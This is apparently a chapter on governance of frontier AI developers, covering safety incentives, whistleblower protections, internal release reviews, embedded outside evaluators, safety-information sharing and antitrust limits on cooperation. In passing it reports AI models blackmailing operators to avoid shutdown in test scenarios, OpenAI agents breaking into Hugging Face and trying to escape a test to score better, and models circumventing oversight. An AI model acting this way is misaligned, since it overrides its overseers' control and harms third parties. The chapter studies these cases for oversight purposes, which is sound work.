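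Injury rates help prevent falls and crushed fingers. They are a poor measure of the chance of a blowout, which depends on things like the condition of the well and whether the crew reacts correctly to a pressure test. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake. If it paid managers according to the share of harmful requests its model refused, they would earn a generous bonus for a model that refused 99.9% of them, even if the remaining 0.1% included working instructions for a biological weapon. Paying managers for the number of safety tests completed would encourage them to run many quick tests. A better bonus might depend on whether outside testers not chosen by the managers found serious faults. The company could hold the money back for several years in case a fault came to light.

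### Leaving, and speaking out

A company can also use employees' shares to deter them from criticising it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company and not to reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

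Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and released former employees from the agreements. But the threat could keep employees quiet without being carried out, since OpenAI had no reason to take shares from someone who stayed quiet. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements, without tying them to vested shares. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce those clauses against people raising safety concerns.

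These agreements make it harder to judge a company by its published values, because former employees are best placed to do so. They also make resignations harder for outsiders to interpret. A safety researcher who leaves without comment may have no complaint, or may have signed such an agreement.

Whistleblower laws cover only some kinds of complaint. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company went public. But much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024, asking companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

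California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made a report each month. They must share reports with officers and directors every quarter, so directors can learn of problems that the chief executive has not mentioned.

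The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may not be covered. It does not cover reports to journalists. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and an employee may find it hard to foresee harm on that scale from one worrying test result.

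## Review inside the company before research and release

Internal review is meant to let employees raise doubts before their company acts, and where it does, they need a whistleblower law less. The White House accord commits its signatories to setting up internal safety teams, but a team can affect a decision only if it sees the evidence in time and the decision-maker has to consider its concerns.

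### Who reviews what

An ethics board considers whether a company should do a certain kind of business at all, such as selling face recognition to the police. It often includes outsiders and usually only advises. A research review examines a project before it starts, or a paper before publication. A release committee judges whether a model is safe enough to launch. Internal auditors check whether the other reviews happen as the company claims, without judging models themselves. They report to the board of directors rather than to management.

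Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, organised these jobs using a scheme from banking in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the researchers and product teams who build a model and are responsible for its risks. The second, which would include a release committee, is the specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit. Schuett argued that this division helps a company find risks that nobody is covering.

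A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the scheme had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks, partly because risk officers and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

In a second paper, from 2023, Schuett argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Auditors could find procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. In 2024, Anthropic discovered that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which is the sort of lapse an auditor looks for. But Schuett warned that audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that auditors may fail to recognise a bad practice.

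### OpenAI's procedure from start to finish

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the second-line role to a Safety Advisory Group. A review starts when OpenAI plans to release a frontier model, or changes an existing one so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for instance by letting customers retrain it. Agents that only OpenAI's staff use also need a review if they are substantially more capable than their predecessors. If it is unclear whether a model needs a review, the group decides.

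OpenAI first runs automated tests of the model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts.

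If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then request more testing, or it can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

The group cannot block anything, because OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements within the group. He could therefore decline to reappoint a member who objects too often.

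A member who loses the argument has no formal right of appeal. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and can review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the framework does not require anyone to alert the committee when the chief executive overrules the group. Any employee may report a suspected violation of the framework, but overruling the group is not one, because the framework allows it.

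OpenAI promises to keep a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases it publishes test results and its reasons for going ahead. It doesn't promise to publish what the group recommended, so an outsider can't tell whether the chief executive followed the advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, also requires it to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

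A panel also depends on the people who collect its evidence and on the time they have. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a safety executive at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right about the automated tests, but laboratory studies are hard to speed up. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the previous month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

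### How Anthropic's procedure differs

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. This formally gives the officer more power than OpenAI's whole advisory group, but the officer is still an employee and may find it hard to refuse the chief executive.

Reviews differ in timing too. Anthropic also writes risk reports at regular intervals, and the one from August 2026 covered the models it had in mid-July. A scheduled review can detect a danger that has grown since the last launch, or one in a model the company doesn't plan to sell. But it can come too late for a launch between two reports, so a company also needs reviews before launch.

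| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **What prompts a review** | A planned release, a major change, or a big advance in internal agents | A release, and a fixed interval of three to six months |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the group | The chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Who can intervene** | The Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, and the board | The board and the trust, whose approval is necessary only when the case relies heavily on other developers' risks |

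### Does review change anything?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues described in a 2021 paper. Researchers who won grants from a large AI programme got no money until they had completed the review. They had to describe their project's risks to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of professors from several disciplines could send the proposal back for more work.

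After a year, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. Few people took part, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. All of the respondents were willing to go through the review again. However, the people who designed the review also evaluated it, there was no comparison group, and respondents might have avoided criticising a panel that could block their future grants. The result is still plausible, because the review took place before the work began, when plans are easy to change, and because the panel controlled the funding.

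Staff doing similar work in technology companies rarely have either advantage. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 of them for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their employers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade product teams. They had little formal authority, so raising a problem was a personal risk, which people from marginalised backgrounds felt most.

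*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, universities, government and nonprofits. Eight worked for organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms, including all the interviewees from health organisations and financial companies. Five of the eight boards could stop a project. Only one of the three interviewees from technology companies had a board, and it reviewed documentation but could not make decisions.

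Review times varied widely. One financial company could approve a low-risk model almost instantly but took between two weeks and a month to approve a complex one. One health organisation took more than a year to review software connected to patients' records. A frontier developer would find a review that long intolerable, since its model might be obsolete by the end.

Ten of the 17 interviewees said that review succeeds when it is part of controls the organisation already has, such as a bank's existing checks on its financial models. Six mentioned support from leaders, and three of them considered it the most important factor. Thirteen named the main obstacle, the conflict with making money. Interviewees also said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

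These are the views of people who take part in reviews, and nobody in the study could define success clearly. Some boards counted approvals or overdue problems. One finance interviewee suggested measuring success by the lack of public failures, but a company could also avoid those by luck. Hadley and colleagues therefore show how boards work and what staff think of them, but not whether products became safer.

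### Two failures at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on questions such as face recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

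The council could not have blocked a product, and Google planned only four meetings for the year, so its collapse is weak evidence about what a stronger board would achieve. It is good evidence, though, that the choice of members matters. Google picked people to represent a range of opinion without first gaining the trust of its own staff, who would have had to give the council information.

The second case, in late 2020, involved the review of a research paper. Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, had written about the risks of large language models with colleagues inside and outside the company. Google cleared the paper for submission to a conference, then told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant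 work, such as research on making models more efficient. Colleagues disputed that Google normally enforced the two-week rule.

Gebru set conditions for staying at Google and asked who had reviewed the paper. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her. Reuters then reported that Google had introduced another review that year for papers on "sensitive topics", and that in at least three cases it had told researchers not to portray its technology negatively. The conference published the paper in March 2021.

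Neither Gebru nor anyone else could tell from Google's procedure whether the company was enforcing scientific standards or suppressing criticism of a technology it wanted to sell. She didn't know the reviewers' names and couldn't appeal to anyone independent of the managers who had made the decision. A company can reasonably check papers for trade secrets or dangerous details, but if the same review also protects its reputation, researchers will learn to avoid the subjects that most need study.

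### Models at work before release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its engineers use it to write code from April, and releases it to customers in July. A review at the end of June protects the customers, but it comes too late to stop the model from damaging the company's own systems or breaking into someone else's during the three months of internal use.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. An assessor who receives only the finished model can't see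 whether the company's monitoring covers every place staff use it.

Written procedures only partly cover internal use and development. OpenAI's governance framework applies to internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development. When OpenAI published that rule in 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

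*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its model Astra was nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, but still referred readers to the 2025 framework.

OpenAI changed its practice after an accident rather than after a review. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which is substantial.

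### Outsiders inside the building

An outside assessor who works on a company's premises can examine models before release and ask staff about them. METR tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the written reasoning the models produce before they answer.

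The arrangements from the autumn go further, but they vary widely. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's four assessors each have a narrower task. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two OpenAI assessors, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and the nonprofit research lab Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

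| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **May see** | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
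| **May publish** | Its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff said | A report on released models only |
| **Host may remove** | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors may tell readers when such restrictions have affected their conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual extra rule for Apollo, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule helps prevent Apollo from repeating an engineer's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most candid evidence. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally,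 but they cannot publish their results on it. This gap is more serious because release reviews are most likely to miss internal models, and the public will learn least about them.

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees with other critics that it falls short of Altman's promise.

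### Better informed, but still a guest

In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated AI research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. This outside criticism apparently led to a better argument, though the model in question had been on sale for months.

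With more access, METR could also disagree about the facts. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

When assessors get deeper access, they can end up publishing less of their evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, under METR's earlier terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. METR had far more information for its November study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Anthropic had no veto over that study but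 redacted it heavily. An assessor who sees more confidential information has more that the company wants to keep out of print, so readers have to rely more on the assessor's judgement.

That makes independence more important. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Goodfire is in a more awkward position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire is said to have turned down.

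An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access, which gives the assessor a reason to stay on good terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether they see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and a harsh report might make that harder to get. The conflict is milder than at Boeing, where the company's own employees helped certify its aircraft for the regulator. METR's and Transluce's staff don't work for the developer.

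Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike METR's team, those examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and they can stay even if the bank wants them to leave.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access directly to it. The committee can halt a release, so a finding that OpenAI removes from the public report could still have consequences if its members are prepared to act on it.

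## Exchange of safety information between developers

If an assessor finds a fault in one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI's safety committee can act on it, but Google's or Meta's models may have the same fault. Developers build similar models in similar ways, and the same people try to misuse all of them, so what one company learns is often useful to the others. The others usually hear about it only if that company decides to help its competitors.

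### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes these three activities, which people often treat as the same thing, by their timing, their direction and the parties involved.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Continuous, usually before any harm | After an incident that meets set criteria, within a fixed period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
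| **Direction** | Both ways between participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| **Parties** | Developers, researchers, governments | The company and a regulator or oversight body | The affected company's technical, legal and security staff, with outside help if they need it |
| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

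An event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could call for response (stopping the agents and closing the security hole), reporting (notifying a regulator) and sharing (warning Anthropic and Google that agents may try to escape a test to score better). The warning would be most valuable if whoever first noticed this tendency gave it before the break-in.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Forum wants such duties to cover only precisely defined events, because vague definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. It would keep the sharing of near misses and early warning signs voluntary, and it warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report.

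The Forum's members benefit from narrow definitions because they are the companies that would have to file the reports. A channel that never triggers a report could also let them discuss problems without regulators knowing. But the Forum is probably right that engineers will let lawyers write their warnings if they expect a regulator to read them.

### Why warn a competitor?

Developers have reason to share safety information because they face the same attackers. Someone who finds a way around one company's safeguards will probably try it on another company's model, and a warning lets that company prepare. Developers also share a reputation, so each has a selfish interest in the others' safety.

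*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes four reasons a developer might withhold safety information. Disclosure might reveal commercial secrets to competitors, damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. The developer might also take these risks while its competitors do not. A legal duty to disclose test results could even discourage thorough testing, since companies that test less would find fewer problems to disclose.

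Free riding makes this worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six developers finds one serious weakness a year that the others' models share. A warning is worth 1 to each company that receives it, while the sender loses 0.6 through staff time, legal review and embarrassment. If all six send warnings, each gains 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. A company that stays silent while the others send theirs gains 5, so each company has a reason to stay silent. If all six do so, none of them gains anything.

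Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. In the example, a silent company would then gain 0 instead of 5, so sending a warning would be the better choice. They also suggest that developers pay a kind of bond on joining and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. But a company can satisfy the reciprocity rule with trivial contributions, so someone has to judge which contributions are trivial. The rule also withholds warnings from companies outside the scheme, whose models may be the least safe.

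### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between American developers is a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as ways around its safeguards.
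- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The Forum had existed for 20 months by then, and sharing information was part of its original purpose. It worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define what they could exchange and set up legal protections. Meanwhile, it tried a simpler approach, making sure that researchers at the other companies knew when Anthropic published several ways around models' safeguards and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its products.

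The agreement's main safeguard is that members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests, detecting attacks, fixing weaknesses in their own systems and planning for incidents. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The limits on use are hard to police because one permitted purpose is making training data that corrects known safety gaps, and engineers who learn how a rival's model fails will still have that knowledge when they return to other work.

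The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, to build channels with governments where needed, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

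In April 2026 journalists reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. But Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that outsiders who do it at industrial scale and against a company's terms copy the capabilities without the safeguards. He added that if they then release the student model openly, anyone can misuse it.

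Information about distillation is the easiest kind for developers to share, because copying costs them all money, the culprit is usually an outsider, and the victim has little to be embarrassed about. The exchange on distillation therefore shows that rivals can cooperate quickly against a common opponent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would warn the others of its own mistakes.

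Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has prevented serious harm or achieved little. Its text is not public, and neither is the number of warnings, who sent them or what the recipients did. The Forum's brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but gives no example that outsiders could check. Much of the shared information has to stay secret, but the Forum could publish how many warnings it passed on, how many members contributed and how long repairs took.

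The agreement is also limited by its membership. xAI and the Chinese developers are outside it, and people who misuse other developers' models can misuse theirs just as easily.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other's testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their findings in August.

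Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), mostly in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. It found that o3, a model trained to reason before answering, generally behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help a simulated user with clearly harmful requests. All the models except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree. In contrived scenarios, every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its operator to avoid being shut down.

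OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few errors but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

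These results are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies' models, because each company wrote its own tests and knew its own models much better than the other's. Models may also behave differently in staged scenarios than in real use. The findings were soon outdated, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before they were published. It is unclear whether either company changed a model because of them.

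The most important limit was that the tests covered only models already on sale, so they could not stop a bad release. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared that including unreleased models would bring more legal scrutiny. That is possible, but companies generally dislike showing competitors their next products, which would explain the choice even without antitrust concerns.

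A competitor has the skill to find faults in a rival's AI system and a commercial reason to look for them, an incentive that a consultant hoping for another contract may lack. It also has a reason to exaggerate the faults it finds. Testing each other at the same time discourages this, because a company that treats its rival unfairly can expect the same in return.

### A dangerous capability found before release

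Suppose a developer's testers find, six weeks before a planned release, that its new model can guide someone with modest training through a stage of making a biological weapon that earlier models couldn't help with. Nobody has been hurt, and no outsider has used the model.

This would not normally count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which mostly covers harm that has already happened. A large developer must send California regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but can decide for itself whether to warn competitors.

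Kolt and colleagues would give government bodies the fullest account, including how the developer trained the model. Other developers and independent experts would learn about the risk and the safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details. They leave the timing open, and ask whether it should depend on the release date or on a capability threshold. One reasonable order would be:

| Whom to tell | When | What they need to know | What to leave out |
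|---|---|---|---|
| **The company's own safety and security staff** | The same day | The full results, since the model is now more dangerous if stolen | The model's dangerous answers, except for the few people who must assess them |
| **Government biosecurity specialists** | Within days, once a second test confirms the result | How much the model adds to what people can already find, and the release plans | Anything they can't store securely |
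| **Independent experts** | While the company is testing its safeguards | Enough to check the finding and attack the safeguards | Training methods |
| **Other developers** | Before release, or at once if their models may already have the capability | The type of capability, how to test for it safely, and which safeguards worked | The model's answers and how the company trained it |
| **The public** | At release | That the model crossed a threshold, and how the company responded | Which stage became easier, and how to get the model to help |

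The model's answers would do the most harm if leaked, followed by the exact questions that produced them. Even naming the stage involved could tell an attacker where to concentrate. But a warning as vague as "our model is worryingly good at biology" gives another developer nothing to test. One compromise is to share a testing method through a secure channel, without the answers, so that each company can examine its own models.

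Removing the developer's name would spare it some embarrassment, but Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may still guess the source from the kind of test. This is especially likely because only a handful of companies could have built the model. Kolt and colleagues would therefore withhold the name mainly from developers and outside experts, and give it to governments.

A warning about a dangerous capability is most useful to developers whose models are about as capable as the sender's, since those models may have the same capability without anyone having noticed. But some theoretical models of AI races predict that companies will cut corners on safety when they learn how close they are to each other. The warning should therefore describe the danger and the remedy, and leave out the release date and the model's general performance. It will still reveal some competitive information, because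 a competitor who hears of a new capability also learns that somebody has achieved it.

### What antitrust law permits

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms to it. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of motive. The law therefore treats developers very differently depending on whether they exchange threat data, agree on tests or agree to slow down.

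Exchanging threat data carries the least antitrust risk. A court would normally apply the rule of reason, and a warning about an attacker doesn't stop anyone competing. In 2015 Congress also exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead thinks this exemption may cover some exchanges between AI developers, but considers it prudent to add explicit wording. A new model's ability to help with biological weapons, for example, is not obviously a cyber threat. Companies also have to keep prices and product plans out of these exchanges.

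**Agreeing on tests** is usually lawful too. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, which can include experiments and the testing of prototypes. The act can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Two developers can design a test together and run it on each other's models, but they take a much bigger legal risk if they also agree that neither will sell a model that fails.

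**Agreeing to slow down** carries the most legal risk, because an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is a textbook antitrust violation. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies antitrust law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have addressed the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who can call a pause, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A formal agreement between the developers risks being illegal per se.

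The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating that would let rival developers trust each other to pause are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an unlawful agreement.

A safety rationale may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall largely on people who are not customers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause. If Congress required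 developers to stop at a certain threshold, the antitrust risk would largely disappear, because developers would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

It is hard to know how much good cooperation antitrust law has prevented, because agreements that companies never made are rarely recorded. The Forum's year of preparation suggests that legal caution delays sharing, but the agreement that followed shows that caution does not always prevent it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues from a practising lawyer's point of view that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want Congress to remove the uncertainty so that it does not deter legitimate work.

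### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published a call for the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes subscriptions worth less.

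Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees, which acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by its own choice. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On this view, Anthropic's November decision to postpone training its next model would be lawful if the company made it alone.

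The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, not merely that they expressed similar opinions. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint must do more than describe companies behaving alike and assert that they conspired. Four supportive statements in one day are suggestive, but none of them set a speed limit or a date. The case appears to be at an early stage, and no ruling has been reported. It may make executives more careful about what they say to each other, whatever the court decides.

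Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between the companies, or at least to allow them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but, the Associated Press reported, said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. OpenAI needed no exemption to let outside assessors in, but antitrust lawyers worry about companies discussing how fast each should train its next model.

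### An exemption, or just guidance?

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, with a companion bill in the House of Representatives. The Act would exempt companies that exchange information or help each other in good faith on listed AI security risks, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, and loss of human control. It would also exempt agreements to delay training or release if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of what they planned to restrict.

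The exemption would apply only if security were practically the sole purpose of the cooperation, and the companies would have to prove this in court. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. But the companies would only need to notify the Justice Department, not get its approval. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so the public might never learn that its main AI suppliers had agreed to hold something back.

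In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, which supports the bill, argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". An exemption should lead to more sharing if fear of legal risk is what mainly stops companies. If little changes, competition or embarrassment was probably the main obstacle. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January.

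Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was describing the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A joint slowdown could protect the leaders' position, particularly if they decided when it ended. This objection is much weaker against exchanging threat data, which doesn't require anyone to produce less.

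The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this question to antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that the 1978 decision allows courts to weigh safety against lost competition. This expert preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes seven anonymous answers, which may not represent the views of antitrust experts in general.

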